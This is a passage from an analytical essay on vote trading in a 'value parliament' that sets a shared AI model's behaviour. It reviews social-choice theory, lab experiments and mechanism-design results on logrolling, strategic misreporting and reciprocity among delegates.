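|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, no trade between pairs: D | +1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | 4–1, passes |
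| Cycle, no trade between pairs: E | −2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 3–2, passes |
| Trade between a pair, no cycle: D | +1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | 3–2, passes |
| Trade between a pair, no cycle: E | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 3–2, passes |

In the upper example, which Miller adapted from Ferejohn, voters 1, 2 and 3 each get −1 if both proposals pass, and all three would prefer that both fail. Because D has four supporters, defeating both proposals requires voters 1 and 2 to switch to voting against D and voter 3 to switch to voting against E, so no two voters can do it alone. The majority preferences still form a cycle: both proposals failing beats both passing, D alone beats both failing, and both passing beats D alone.

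In the lower example, voters 1 and 2 each get −1 if both proposals pass. Voter 1 trades his vote on D for voter 2's vote on E, both proposals fail, and the two traders get 0. This minority of two has overturned the result that the other three voters all preferred, which is the Condorcet winner. There is no cycle.

Koehler's equivalence therefore fails in both directions once an assembly has five members. Miller notes that Koehler's proof covers three voters and two issues, where any two traders form a majority. Miller instead counts everyone who gains from a trade, including bystanders. There must be a cycle if a majority gains, but there may be none if only a minority does. This result assumes separable preferences, which Miller considers quite implausible in many cases. In a parliament of three equal delegations, a trade between two of them always shows that no Condorcet winner exists.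 In a parliament with many small delegations, a trade may instead defeat a Condorcet winner.

### Why trades between pairs run out

Neither Miller nor Koehler showed where a series of trades would actually end. Ferejohn had written that "we really know very little theoretically about vote trading", and according to Casella and Macé such frustration largely stopped theoretical work on the subject for decades. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, took it up again, and the journal *Econometrica* published the paper the following year. They treat trading as a mechanical procedure:

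1. Each delegate starts with one vote on every issue. Votes work like physical ballots, as in the Riker–Brams example.
2. Look for a group of delegates who could redistribute their votes so that every member of the group would be strictly better off if the parliament voted immediately.
3. If there is no such group, stop. If there is one, carry out its trade. If there are several, pick one by some rule, perhaps at random or by the size of the gain.
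4. Repeat from the new distribution of votes.

Trading stops at a stable allocation, a distribution of votes from which no permitted group wants to trade further. Stable allocations always exist, because if one delegate held a majority of the votes on every issue, the others could offer that delegate nothing and could not change any result. Casella and Palfrey asked whether ordinary trading reaches a stable allocation.

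For trades between pairs, their proof uses what they call a voter's score, which is the number of votes he holds on each issue times his intensity on that issue, summed over all issues. In the Riker–Brams table, voter 2 starts with one vote on each proposal and intensities of 2, 4, 4, 2, 3 and 3, so his score is 18. When he trades his vote on X (intensity 2) for a vote on Y (intensity 4), his score rises to 20. Voter 3's score also rises from 18 to 20. Voter 1's payoff falls from 2 to −4, but his score stays at 18 because he still holds the same votes.

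A voter's payoff can rise or fall as others trade, but his score changes only when he trades himself. In a simple trade between two voters, both scores always rise, because each gives up a vote on a proposal he cares less about for a vote on one he cares more about. Scores can't rise forever. Voter 2's, for example, can't exceed 54, which he would reach if he held all three votes on all six proposals. Since there are only finitely many ways to distribute the votes and a voter's score rises with each trade, he can trade only a limited number of times.

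A score can fall for two reasons. A voter may have to hand over several votes on one issue to reverse a wide margin. If he hands over no more than necessary, the issue is left with a margin of one vote, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Voters may also trade extra votes that don't affect any result. Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and four proposals, in which pairs trade such votes along with useful ones. After four trades everyone holds the votes they started with, so the same trades can begin again. If pairs exchange only the votes they need, every sequence of trades ends, whichever rule picks the next trade.

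### When larger groups can trade

Larger groups can keep trading forever, even without extra votes. Casella and Palfrey show this with seven voters and four proposals. Voters 1 to 4 each gain 2 from a favourite proposal and lose 1 from each of the other three. Voters 5 to 7 gain 1 from every proposal. All four proposals pass by four votes to three, leaving voters 1 to 4 with −1 each.

These four then make a joint deal. Voters 1 and 2 exchange votes so that both their favourites fail, and voters 3 and 4 do the same. Nothing passes, and each of the four has 0. Voters 1 and 2 then trade back, so their favourites pass and they have 1 each, while voters 3 and 4 have −2. Voters 3 and 4 also trade back, which raises them to −1 and returns everybody to the start. Every trade benefited everyone who made it. The earlier proof fails for the joint deal because each voter gives up a vote on his favourite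 proposal, which lowers his score from 5 to 4. He agrees only because the other pair's exchange defeats two more proposals he dislikes.

Riker and Brams were therefore right that large groups can cause endless trading, but Casella and Palfrey proved that from any starting point, some sequence of trades ends at a stable allocation. We can construct such a sequence by giving each delegate a number and choosing the trades as follows.

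- If a group could profit by reversing an issue with a margin wider than one vote, let it do so with just enough votes to leave a one-vote margin. This can happen at most once for each issue.
- Otherwise, any group that wants to trade can get its result by moving a single vote on each issue. Choose who gives and who receives so that the group's lowest-numbered member gets a vote on every issue he newly wins, and gives up at most one on each issue he newly loses. He gains overall, so his score rises.

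Delegate 1 is the lowest-numbered member of any group he joins, so his score rises whenever he makes a trade of the second kind. Because scores have a maximum, he must eventually stop. Delegate 2's score can fall only in trades that include delegate 1 or in the limited number of trades of the first kind. Once those run out, he must stop too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining delegate in turn.

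A parliament could reach a stable allocation without deliberately following this sequence. If trades are picked at random, and every available trade has some probability of being picked, trading eventually reaches one with probability 1, because some sequence of trades leads to a stable allocation from every distribution of votes.

This supports part of Tullock's second claim, but Casella and Macé point out that only the cycles of trades end, and the majority cycles remain. In the assistant example, once A and B have traded and P and Q are due to pass, B and C would both still prefer that only Q pass. They can't get that result because A now holds two of the three votes on P, including one that was B's. Park argued that a majority would overturn any result other than the Condorcet winner, but he didn't specify the rules of trading. His conclusion would be much more plausible if B could go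 back on its deal.

Where trading stops can also depend on who trades first. In the assistant example, each of the three possible first trades leads to a stable allocation that leaves a different delegation worse off. Trading produces a decision even though the parliament has no Condorcet winner, but that decision reflects little more than which two delegations traded first.

### What a stable allocation guarantees

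If a group of any size may trade, including the whole parliament, then every stable allocation leads to a Pareto optimal outcome. If some other outcome would be better for everyone, the delegates could all trade together to reach it, so the allocation would not have been stable. When only pairs may trade, a stable allocation can lead to an outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. The three Riker–Brams voters, for example, can get stuck on 0 each when they could all have 2.

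Suppose those three voters may also trade as a group. From 0 each, they would return to the original distribution, with 2 each, and the pairs could start trading again. But trading can also stop for good. Casella and Macé point out that after voters 2 and 3 have traded on X and Y, they can trade again on W and V. Voter 2 loses 4 from W and voter 3 loses 4 from V, so each gives up the other proposal, worth 3 to him, to defeat the one he loses from.

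| Stage | Proposals that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | X, Y, W, Z, T, V | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade on W and V | Z, T | −8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

All four proposals that voter 1 supported have failed, and the two he opposed, Z and T, have passed. He would trade to defeat either one, but his votes on the other four proposals can no longer change any result. The outcome is Pareto optimal because voters 2 and 3 have a total of 10 between them, the most that any combination of the six proposals can give them. Any change would therefore hurt at least one of them.

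Trading replaced one Pareto optimal outcome with another, cut the total by two-thirds and put the entire loss on voter 1. So the theorem does not protect a delegate in voter 1's position from such a loss.

A stable allocation doesn't have to lead to the Condorcet winner either. When groups of any size may trade, trading can't permanently overturn the winner if there are only three voters or only two issues. With three voters, any two are a majority, so if the untraded result is the Condorcet winner, no two of them want to leave it. With two issues, a profitable trade has to reverse both, so trading can only switch between the untraded result and its exact opposite. The voters divide into two camps by which of these they prefer. Traders always belong to the same camp, so votes never pass between camps, and the larger camp can always secure the result it prefers in the end. In the lower of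 Miller's two examples, after voters 1 and 2 have defeated both proposals, voters 3 and 4 can trade and restore them.

The protection does not hold outside those special cases. Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and three proposals where the untraded result is the Condorcet winner. The first three rows of the table show what each proposal is worth to each voter if it passes, and the remaining rows show what each voter gets at each stage.

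| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of D | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Value of E | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Value of F | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| No trades: D, E and F pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade: F passes | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| After voters 4 and 5 trade: D, E and F pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade: D passes | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

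The second trade undoes the effect of the first, as it would with two issues, but it doesn't return the votes to their original owners. The new distribution makes the third trade possible. Voters 2, 4 and 5 would all prefer the untraded result, but voter 3 now holds three of the five votes on E and won't give up that majority. The total has also fallen from 5 to 1.

### Delegates who look ahead

Voter 2 opened the trading in that example and fared worst. His first trade raised his payoff from −2 to 4, but it set off others that left him with −7. He was myopic, judging the trade as if the parliament were about to vote. A farsighted trader would compare the result at the moment of trading with the result after everyone else had finished trading, and might have refused.

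Casella and Palfrey studied farsighted trading in a separate paper, also from 2018, which Casella and Macé summarise. They found that myopic trading always has some route to a stable allocation but farsighted trading may have none, although they had expected foresight to help. Foresight makes some trades less attractive, but it also lets a delegate accept a deal that hurts him now if he expects later trades to make up for it. These additional trades make it harder for a distribution of votes to remain stable.

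Farsighted trading also can't lead to the Condorcet winner. That winner can only be the result of voting without trades, so if a series of trades ended there, the delegates who made the first trade would have gained nothing by it. Farsighted delegates would not make such a trade, so the Condorcet winner can be the outcome only if nobody trades.

These results depend on one definition of foresight, and Casella and Macé say that scholars should try others. They also think such foresight is unlikely in practice, because each trader would have to predict every trade that follows their own. That seems right for human legislators. Software delegates could perhaps search much further ahead, at least in a small parliament, but the theory gives no reason to expect that this would help.

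### How people trade in a laboratory

Experiments on vote trading are rare. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook ran the pioneering one in 1980. Their subjects bargained face to face, and the researchers mainly wanted to compare predictions from cooperative game theory, which studies the agreements groups can reach. Testing the trading procedure requires following trades one by one, which the study did not do.

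Casella and Palfrey ran that test at Columbia University in November 2014, with 85 students in committees of five, and describe the design in a draft of *Trading Votes for Votes* (2017). Each committee faced two or three issues, and everyone could see a table of what each issue was worth to each member. A subject could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another. If someone accepted, the subject who made the offer saw how the trade would affect the results and could confirm or reject it. The market stayed open for two or three minutes, plus ten seconds after each trade. The computer then cast all votes according to their owners' interests, and subjects earned money based on the results.

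The researchers used three tables of values, one with two issues and two with three. Ninety-six per cent of committees made at least one trade.

| Measure | Two issues | Three issues, first table | Three issues, second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trades per round | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Final allocations that were stable | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Trades that raised both traders' payoffs at once | 17% | 26% | 18% |

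The published version, *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2021), draws the same main conclusion, that allocations move towards stability. Casella and Macé put the overall share of stable final allocations at more than two-thirds. Careless trading can also produce stability, which makes that figure less impressive. If somebody trades for an extra vote for the side that is already winning, the margin widens, no single vote is pivotal and profitable trades between two people may disappear. Casella and Palfrey therefore compared the subjects with 5,000 simulated rounds of random trading, and the subjects still ended closer to stability. Who held which votes is better evidence. The theory predicted that subjects in certain positions would end up with more than one vote on an issue in 14 cases and with fewer than one in 15, and the averages went in the predicted direction in all 29.

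The individual trades fit the theory much less well. Only about a fifth of them raised both traders' payoffs, though under random trading only 1 to 3 per cent would have. More than 40 per cent changed neither trader's payoff. Many subjects collected votes on the issues they cared about most even when the extra votes didn't change the result. Casella and Palfrey think this was probably a precaution against later trades. The subjects did not seem to want these votes for their own sake, since they usually stopped trading while many were still available.

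Traders took precautions, but Casella and Palfrey concluded that their data clearly rejected farsighted trading. Only 4 to 6 per cent of trades left both traders better off at the end of the round than they had been when they made the trade. With three issues, 12 to 14 per cent of trades left both worse off.

Despite all this activity, the most common outcome for every table of values was the result without trading. That result was also the Condorcet winner in all three tables, including one where the theory predicted that trading would end somewhere else. The experiment can't separate a pull toward the Condorcet winner from inertia, since extra votes on the winning side make results harder to change. For these tables the inertia happened to help, because the result without trading also gave the committee its highest total payoff. Trades that didn't change the result helped protect it from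 trades that would have lowered that total.

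## Trading without knowing the other delegates' priorities

The trades described so far, including those in Casella and Palfrey's experiment, were all between people who knew each other's preferences. In a value parliament, a delegate may know only its own preferences, and the others may have good reasons not to reveal theirs.

Suppose the animal-welfare advocates (B) secretly like P, the setting about mocking religion, and would gain 1 from it instead of losing 1. If they say so, they vote for P alongside the traditionalists (A), and P passes. Q, B's own setting on meat recipes, still fails, so B ends up with 1. If B pretends to oppose P, the traditionalists will offer their vote on Q in exchange for a vote on P that B would cast anyway. Both settings then pass, and B gets 1 + 5 = 6.

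Asking the delegates how much they care does not solve the problem, because they can exaggerate. Suppose the AI adopts any setting whose stated values add up to more than 0. With honest numbers, P has a sum of +2, so the AI adopts it and the civil libertarians (C) lose 2. If C claims it would lose 5, the sum falls to −1 and the AI rejects P. If every delegation states the largest number allowed, say 5, each setting has a sum of 5 − 5 − 5 = −5 and fails, as it would in a majority vote without trading.

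Matthew Jones's *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) gives this temptation to lie as one reason to study voters who know nothing about their trading partners. Another is that politicians can keep their intentions secret even on famous votes, such as John McCain's 2017 vote on Obamacare.

### A trade with a stranger

Jones's model has 11 voters, two issues and one possible trade.

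1. Each voter draws a value between −1 and +1 for each issue. Everyone knows the probability distribution that the values come from, but sees only their own draw.
2. Two voters who know nothing about each other may each offer a vote on one issue for a vote on the other. They can offer this in either direction, in both or not at all. If their offers match, they swap.
3. Everyone votes. A voter gains their value for an issue if it passes and loses it if it fails, so reversing a result is worth twice the value.

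Take a voter who gives up a vote on issue 2 to get one on issue 1. Her values are u₁ and u₂, and the bars in the formula mean that only their size counts:

**Expected gain = 2|u₁| × d₁ × p₁ − 2|u₂| × d₂ × p₂**

Here d₁ is the probability that her partner disagrees with her on issue 1, and p₁ is the probability that the partner's vote is pivotal if they disagree. The first half of the formula is what she gains if the vote she acquires decides issue 1. The second half is what she loses if the vote she gives up would have decided issue 2, where d₂ is the probability that the partner disagrees with her on that issue and p₂ is the probability that her own vote is pivotal if they disagree.

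With 11 voters, the partner's vote on issue 1 is pivotal only if the nine voters outside the trade split five against her and four with her. If support is evenly balanced, the probability of this is 126/512, or about 25 per cent. The partner already agrees with her half the time, so the trade changes the result on issue 1 only about one time in eight. At least three-quarters of trades change the result on neither issue.

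When voters know each other's preferences, as in the Riker–Brams example, nobody would make a useless trade. Delegates who don't know each other's priorities can't tell in advance which trades are useless. Collecting votes on a favourite issue therefore makes more sense for them than it did for the many students who did so in Casella and Palfrey's experiment.

Whether an offer is worth making depends on what other people offer, so Jones looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no voter can gain by changing only their own. He proves that there is always at least one in which trades occur. If the distribution is symmetric, meaning that any pair of values is as common as the same pair with both signs reversed, the probabilities in the two halves of the formula are equal and cancel. Each voter should then give up a vote on the issue they care less about, which Jones calls the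 naive strategy.

Voters behave more strangely when an issue is unbalanced. In one of Jones's examples, 70 per cent of voters oppose issue 1 and the public is evenly split on issue 2. A voter with values of +0.8 and +0.4 gains on average from giving up either vote. Issue 1 will probably fail whatever she does, so her vote for it is worth less than 0.8 suggests. A voter with −0.9 and +0.4 should give up neither. He cares more about defeating issue 1, but his vote is rarely needed to defeat it. If an issue is lopsided enough, almost nobody offers to trade on it.

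### How often a trade helps the group

Jones measures the effect on the group by the utilitarian sum. The journal version, *Equilibria and group welfare in vote trading systems* (Jones, 2025), adds the average change in this sum per trade and extends the test on survey data. In the table, a trade counts as helpful if it raises the expected sum across all 11 voters, given the values of the voter who offers it.

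| Distribution of values | Offered trades that help the group | Average change in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all values equally likely | 1/9 (about 11%) | −0.082 |
| Correlated: 40% of voters oppose issue 1 and favour issue 2 | 18.5% | −0.054 |
| Skewed: strong opponents, mild supporters | about 95% | +1.023 |
| Mostly indifferent voters | 24.5% | −0.033 |
| Mostly passionate voters | 0% | −0.197 |
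| US survey: inequality and regulation | 38.5% | not reported |
| US survey: all 45 pairs of ten issues | about a third | −0.08 |

Voters offer these trades because they expect to gain from them, but the group loses in all but one of the cases with a reported average.

In the uniform case, trades lose value on average because they hurt bystanders more than they help the traders. When a trade reverses the result on an issue, the voter who got the deciding vote had chosen the issue she cared about more, so she gains 2/3, the average of the larger of two random intensities. Her partner gave up his vote on the issue he cared about less, so he loses 1/3 on average. One vote can reverse the result only if the nine bystanders were split five to four against the change. Four winners and four losers cancel out on average, leaving one loser with an average intensity of 1/2. The total is 2/3 − 1/3 −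 1/2 = −1/6. Doubling this, because each reversal counts twice, and multiplying by the average of 0.246 reversals per trade gives Jones's −0.082.

The size of the group doesn't affect this argument. In a parliament of 1,001 delegates a trade would hardly ever matter, but when it did, one more bystander would still lose than win. Jones finds that the average effect gets closer to 0 as the group grows but stays negative.

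The survey cases use the 2020 American National Election Studies, in which respondents rated their views from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Jones smoothed the answers into a distribution and imagined a committee of people with such views trading votes. His 2024 version covered government action on inequality and the overall level of regulation. He concluded from the 38.5 per cent that trading would probably harm the group, although a minority of very good trades could in principle outweigh many slightly bad ones. The 2025 version addresses this objection with the average of −0.08 over every pairing of ten issues, including school vaccine requirements, background checks for gun buyers and a universal basic income.

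These trades are still simulated. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing 7, so the survey has the same weakness as having an AI ask delegates how much they care.

### Why passionate bystanders matter

A trader's gap is the difference between how much they care about each of the two issues. In Jones's symmetric cases, his welfare formula implies that a trade raises expected total welfare only if the trader's gap plus the average gap of a partner is more than twice the average intensity of a bystander. The bystander's intensity counts twice because the trade can reverse the outcome on either issue.

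| Distribution | Partner's average gap | Bystander's average intensity | Gap the trader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly indifferent | 4/15 | 1/3 | more than 2/5 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/2 | more than 2/3 |
| Mostly passionate | 4/15 | 2/3 | more than 16/15 |

A gap can't be larger than 1, so no trade among mostly passionate voters can pass the test. The traders' gaps are as large on average among passionate voters as among indifferent ones. Trades among passionate voters do more harm only because the bystanders care more about the results the traders overturn.

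The skewed case is the exception because Jones designed it to favour trading in one direction. Half the voters oppose each issue, most of them strongly, with an average intensity of 5/6. The other half support it, most of them weakly, with an average intensity of 1/6. When a trade defeats an issue that would have passed by one vote, four bystanders gain about 5/6 each and five lose about 1/6 each, so the bystanders' total gain is much larger than their total loss. Buchanan and Tullock had this sort of situation in mind, in which an intense minority faces a majority that hardly cares.

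Jones concludes that trading helps only when the stakes are low enough for most voters to be largely indifferent. He admits this is surprising, because earlier research found that trading helps more when people's preferences differ widely. He attributes the difference in findings to the rules, since voters in those studies received money for their votes or kept some influence after losing, while losers under majority rule get nothing.

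This is bad for a parliament of people with strong moral convictions, but how bad depends on how many issues each person feels strongly about. Jones's passionate voters usually care a lot about both issues, so the gap between how much they care about each is small. Suppose instead that every voter cares intensely about one issue, with a value of 1 or −1, and not at all about the other. Each trader then has a gap of 1, and the average bystander has an intensity of 1/2. The two gaps add up to 2, which is more than twice the bystander's intensity, so every trade passes the test even though every voter is passionate about something.

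The same arithmetic applies to the shared assistant. The traditionalists and the animal-welfare advocates each have a gap of 4, for a total of 8, so their trade raised the sum only if the civil libertarians lost less than 4 on each setting.

Vote trading could therefore work well in a parliament whose delegates care about different issues, but would probably work badly if they all saw a moral principle at stake in every issue. The second case seems more likely when the issues are highly controversial, because many outlooks care about those.

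### Charging for trades

Jones sees some hope because the trades that help the group most are also the most profitable for the traders. A charge could therefore discourage the harmful ones. In the uniform case, a trade helps the group only if the trader's gap is more than 2/3, so he suggests charging each trader 2/3.

The fee would have to be much smaller. With 11 voters, a trade is unlikely to change the outcome, so a trader expects to gain only about a quarter of the gap. A fee of about 0.16 would therefore stop the trades with gaps below 2/3, while a fee of 2/3 would stop all trading.

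Either fee would have to be charged in some currency other than votes, which are all the delegates have. A single fee would work only for symmetric distributions. For other distributions, the right fee differs between kinds of trader, and Jones notes that in extreme cases the parliament would have to pay some voters to trade.

### When everyone may trade

The main model allows only one trade. Jones also considers a version in which all voters pair up at random, so 11 voters form five pairs and one person has no partner. Each voter's chance of being pivotal then depends on what the other pairs do. This is hard to solve exactly, so he approximates it by treating the other votes as independent.

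Surprisingly little changes when delegates don't know each other's priorities. In the symmetric cases, the naive strategy is still an equilibrium, because other delegates' trades are as likely to add support to an issue as to take it away, so a delegate who doesn't know their direction can't plan around them.

The skewed case changes more because its trades mostly move votes towards "no". Once several pairs have traded, an issue is likely to be failing by more than one vote, so another vote against it makes no difference. Each trade is then less likely to matter and benefits the group less. Some trades that helped the group when only one pair could trade now harm it. The best case for trading in Jones's paper is therefore weaker when everyone trades.

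This version does not test the Riker–Brams paradox, which came from a chain of trades. Here each voter trades at most once, and nobody reacts to an earlier trade.

### Limits of the model

In Jones's main model, as in Casella and Palfrey's, voters are myopic. They can swap votes only one for one, so they can't offer several minor votes for one that is vital to them, and larger groups can't make joint deals. Jones lists all three limits as subjects for later work.

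The assumption that each voter draws values independently of the others also fits a value parliament badly, because delegates for the same value system would vote alike and everyone would know roughly what they stood for. The civil libertarians would probably know that the traditionalists favour P, but they might not know how much the traditionalists would give up for it. Jones suggests studying voters with partial information about their partners, which would be closer to this situation.

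The results also depend on adding up different people's gains, which is questionable when the delegates represent rival moral outlooks. The symmetric cases partly avoid this problem. Before the two traders are chosen at random and the values are drawn, all 11 voters face the same prospects, so a negative average for the group means that each of them expects to lose. They would all agree to ban trading, but the chosen pair would want to trade once they had seen their values, much as the Riker–Brams voters would ban trades that they would otherwise make. A real delegate, however, already knows which value system it represents and may expect to be an unusually successful trader.

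Jones has revised the model, but no one else seems to have tested or extended it as of 2026. His figures are best read as evidence about which conditions make trading harmful, not as estimates of how much a real parliament would lose.

### Rules that reward honest priorities

For decisions on several yes-or-no issues, *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) uses earlier work on dividing private goods to show that if a voting rule always leads to a Pareto optimal outcome and nobody can ever gain by misstating their preferences, one person must decide everything. A parliament that wants Pareto optimal outcomes without a dictator must therefore accept that delegates can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

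One approach, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges a voter who changes the result the net loss this causes everyone else, so exaggerating can cost more than it gains. Traders would then pay for exactly the external costs that Jones's bystanders bear. However, *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) points out that the mechanism involves vote buying. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) also studies voters who privately know how strongly they care, but these voters trade votes for money on a single decision.

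Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007) found a way to do without payments by linking many decisions. Each person reports their preferences on all the decisions at once, and the reports must match the frequencies that the rule's designer expects. If the designer expects someone to feel strongly about three issues in ten, that person may call only three in ten important, so they cannot claim that everything is paramount.

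The restriction can also force honest people to misreport. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (2022) explains that a person whose actual preferences don't match the expected frequencies can't report them exactly, so the original proof focuses on people who lie as little as the rule allows. According to Casella and Macé, full efficiency requires the number of linked decisions to approach infinity. It also requires each person's values to be independent across decisions and to follow the same distribution. Moral outlooks are unlikely to meet these conditions, since a delegate who cares about animals will care about every issue that affects them.

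Casella's storable votes are simpler. Each voter gets a fixed number of votes to spread over several issues. Casella and Macé describe this as trading votes with oneself, because using an extra vote on one issue leaves one fewer for the others. In the assistant example, each delegation could have three votes to spread across the settings instead of one vote on each. If each puts all three on its favourite, P, Q and R all pass without opposition, and the delegations get 3, 3 and 1. None of them can do better by moving its votes. For example, if C used its three votes against P, it would only force a tie there and leave R with no votes.

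Storable votes can also help a delegation that loses every ordinary vote. Such a delegation has no pivotal vote to offer a trading partner, but it can save its votes for one issue and sometimes win. Casella and Macé report that, in a large electorate, adding one bonus vote to the usual one per issue raises expected welfare above its level under majority voting, whatever the bonus vote's weight. The result assumes that voters' values are independent and that neither side of an issue is predictably larger or more passionate.

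Storable votes don't guarantee fully honest signals, because a voter also has to guess where extra votes are likely to matter. Someone whose most important issue looks hopeless may use their extra votes on a closer contest instead. Storable votes also replace exchanges between delegates without making those exchanges more honest, so where delegates still trade with each other, B can go on pretending to oppose P.

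## Promises that nobody enforces, and what legislatures show

In the trades described so far, delegates swapped ballots. Once the animal-welfare advocates (B) had given the traditionalists (A) their vote on P, the setting about mocking religion, they could not take it back. Legislators can't hand over their ballots. A member who wants a colleague's vote can only promise to return the favour, and the colleague can't sue him if he breaks that promise.

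Suppose the delegations in the shared assistant example can make promises but not enforce them, and the parliament votes on P before Q, the meat-recipe setting. If B votes for P as agreed, P passes. A then ends up with 5 − 1 = 4 if it keeps its promise to support Q, and with 5 if it doesn't. If A breaks its promise, Q fails and B is left with −1. B can anticipate this, so it votes against P, and neither setting passes. If the parliament voted on Q first, B would be the one tempted to break its promise.

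Adding more issues doesn't help if everyone knows which one comes last. Nobody has a reason to vote against their own view on the last issue, because no one can repay them with a later vote. So a vote on the second-last issue can't earn a reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier issue. Selfish delegates who think this far ahead end up with the same result as if they hadn't traded.

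The civil libertarians (C) are better off when the deal between A and B collapses, because they end up with 0 instead of a loss of 4. Enforcement serves the delegates who make a deal, so a parliament that makes promises binding also makes harm to delegates outside the deal harder to avoid.

### When the same members meet again

Promises become more credible if the same members will deal with each other again. Suppose that in every session, each of N members has one project, which gives its owner a gain of H and every other member a loss of L. If all the projects pass, each member gets H − (N − 1) × L, so everyone gains if H is greater than (N − 1) × L. If N = 3, H = 6 and L = 2, each member gets 6 − 4 = 2.

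Suppose also that a project needs every member's vote, and that a single broken promise ends all cooperation from then on. The member whose project comes up first has the most to gain by cheating. He can collect H and then vote down the other projects, which saves him (N − 1) × L. In return he gives up H − (N − 1) × L in every later session. Let d be the weight he puts on the next session compared with this one, so that d = 0.9 means a gain next session counts for 90 per cent as much as a gain now. The losses in all later sessions then add up to d/(1 − d) times the loss in one. Keeping his word is at least as good as cheating if

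**d ≥ (N − 1) × L / H**

With the numbers above, d has to be at least 2/3. The right-hand side is less than 1 exactly when the projects together benefit everyone. Members who are patient enough can therefore sustain an agreement of this kind exactly when it is good for all of them.

Majority rule undermines this result, because two of the three members can make a deal without the third. Suppose each project is worth only 3 to its owner and still costs each of the others 2. Each trader gains 3 − 2 = 1 per session, and the outsider loses 4. The trader whose project is voted on first can save 2 by cheating but gives up 1 in every later session, so the deal holds if d is at least 2/3. Members patient enough to keep the beneficial agreement among three are therefore patient enough to keep this harmful one between two.

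Volden and Carrubba (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, studied which rules a legislature would choose if its members foresaw these pressures. In advance, members have reasons to prefer an arrangement that includes everybody, but when they trade, a bare majority can do better by leaving the others out. In the example with H = 6, two members who trade without the third get 4 each instead of 2. Volden and Carrubba found that legislatures would almost never choose rules that guaranteed either bare majorities or projects for everyone. Depending on the conditions and the voting rule, coalitions could be any size from the smallest majority to the whole chamber.

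Outsiders also have more room to act when promises don't bind. Hortala-Vallve (2011), in *Generous Legislators?*, modelled bargaining as a repeated game and found that the members whom a deal hurts most may break it up by supporting someone else's bill and asking for nothing in return. The assistant example shows why. C can offer to vote for P and ask for nothing in return. A then no longer needs B, and gets 5 instead of 4 because Q fails. C loses 2 on P instead of 4 on P and Q, and B ends up with −1. C couldn't do this when A and B had already swapped ballots.

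Whether this applies to a value parliament depends on how often it meets. Delegates can punish a broken promise in a later session if the parliament revises an assistant's settings every year, but not if it fixes them once. Delegates who meet every year might also be unusually patient, since some would represent religious traditions, which outlast any legislator.

### Trust among strangers

People often honor each other's trust even when they have nothing to gain by it later. Fischbacher and Schudy tested whether this is enough for vote trading in *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform* (working paper 2010, published in *Public Choice* in 2014). Their subjects were 219 students at the University of Konstanz, who sat at separate computers in committees of three and could not communicate. Each committee faced three bills, each of which gave one member 6 points and cost the other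 two 2 points each. Everyone knew these numbers. The students played twelve rounds, and the computer reshuffled the committees after each round so that nobody could build up a reputation.

The researchers put the bills to a majority vote one at a time. If everyone were selfish, all three would fail. But many members voted for bills that cost them points, apparently hoping the bill's owner would return the favour. Some committees voted by open ballot, so members could see who had supported them, and others by secret ballot, where they saw only the result.

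Fischbacher and Schudy's later paper, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020), compared these committees with others in which one member, the chair, chose the order of the votes. The table gives the share of members who voted for a proposal that would lose them points, and the average number of proposals that passed.

| Ballot and order | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal | Proposals passed (of 3) |
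|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% | 1.14 |
| Secret, chair chooses | 45% | 32% | 20% | 1.53 |
| Open, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% | 1.75 |
| Open, chair chooses | 75% | 51% | 28% | 2.16 |

In every version, support fell from one proposal to the next. The owners of the second and third proposals both had a reason to win over the owner of the first. By the third vote, the other two members' proposals had already been voted on, so only gratitude could lead them to support the last one.

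With open ballots and a random order, a member whose proposal had come first repaid support from the owner of the second proposal only 39 per cent of the time, and from the owner of the third only 25 per cent. Members who had received no support helped others less than 5 per cent of the time. Voting for someone else's proposal lost the voter 2 points and could bring back 6, so the voter gained on average if the chance of repayment was above one in three. The owner of the second proposal gained an average of 1.15 points by supporting the first when ballots were open, and lost an average of 0.31 when they were secret.

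Most of the unspoken bargains were not kept, but when votes were public, enough members returned the favor to make trusting them worthwhile. Buchanan and Tullock argued that voters in a referendum can't trade because nobody can check how they voted. Hiding the votes roughly halved support for the first proposal when the order was random, which supports their argument. But some trading continued, although their argument suggests it would stop.

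By design, every proposal that passed raised the committee's total by 2, so more trading always meant a higher utilitarian sum, but some members could still lose. If the first two proposals pass and the third fails, the owners of the first two get 4 each and the third member loses 4, much as C loses when A and B trade.

### Refusing a good deal in the hope of a better one

Fischbacher and Schudy also let some committees adopt all three bills together by unanimous vote before voting on them one by one. Adopting the package would give every member 2 points. A selfish member should have accepted it, since selfish members would reject every bill in the separate votes. But the package failed in nearly two-thirds of cases when the separate votes were to be open, and in nearly half when they were to be secret.

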